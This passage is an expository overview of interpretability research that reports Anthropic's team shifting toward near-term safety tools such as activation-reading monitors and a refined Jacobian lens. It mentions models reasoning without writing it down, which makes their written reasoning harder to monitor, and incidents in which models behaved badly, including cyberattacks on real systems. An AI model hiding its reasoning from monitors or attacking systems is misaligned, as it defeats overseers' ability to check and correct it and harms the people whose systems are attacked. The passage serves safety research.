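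Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

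One reason for the change is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators need to understand incidents in which models have behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems. They often ask what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation led to its decision. Reading the activations may answer the first question, but the second is about causes, so it also requires interventions or circuits.

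*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers cannot pursue understanding and practical results side by side, because improving the measured results will crowd out understanding. This can happen if the measure is something like a monitor's accuracy on familiar data, which can rise without anyone learning how the model works. The risk is smaller when researchers measure success by how well they predict the effects of new interventions. Anthropic's team also still has basic research among its priorities, including how models reason and generalise.

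Some newer tools also draw on both approaches. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is used to identify the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, but unlike a probe, it does not learn them from labelled examples. A Jacobian measures how much a small change in each earlier value would change each later one, and the lens averages these effects over many positions in text. The lens therefore interprets activations by their influence on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise to this average. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.
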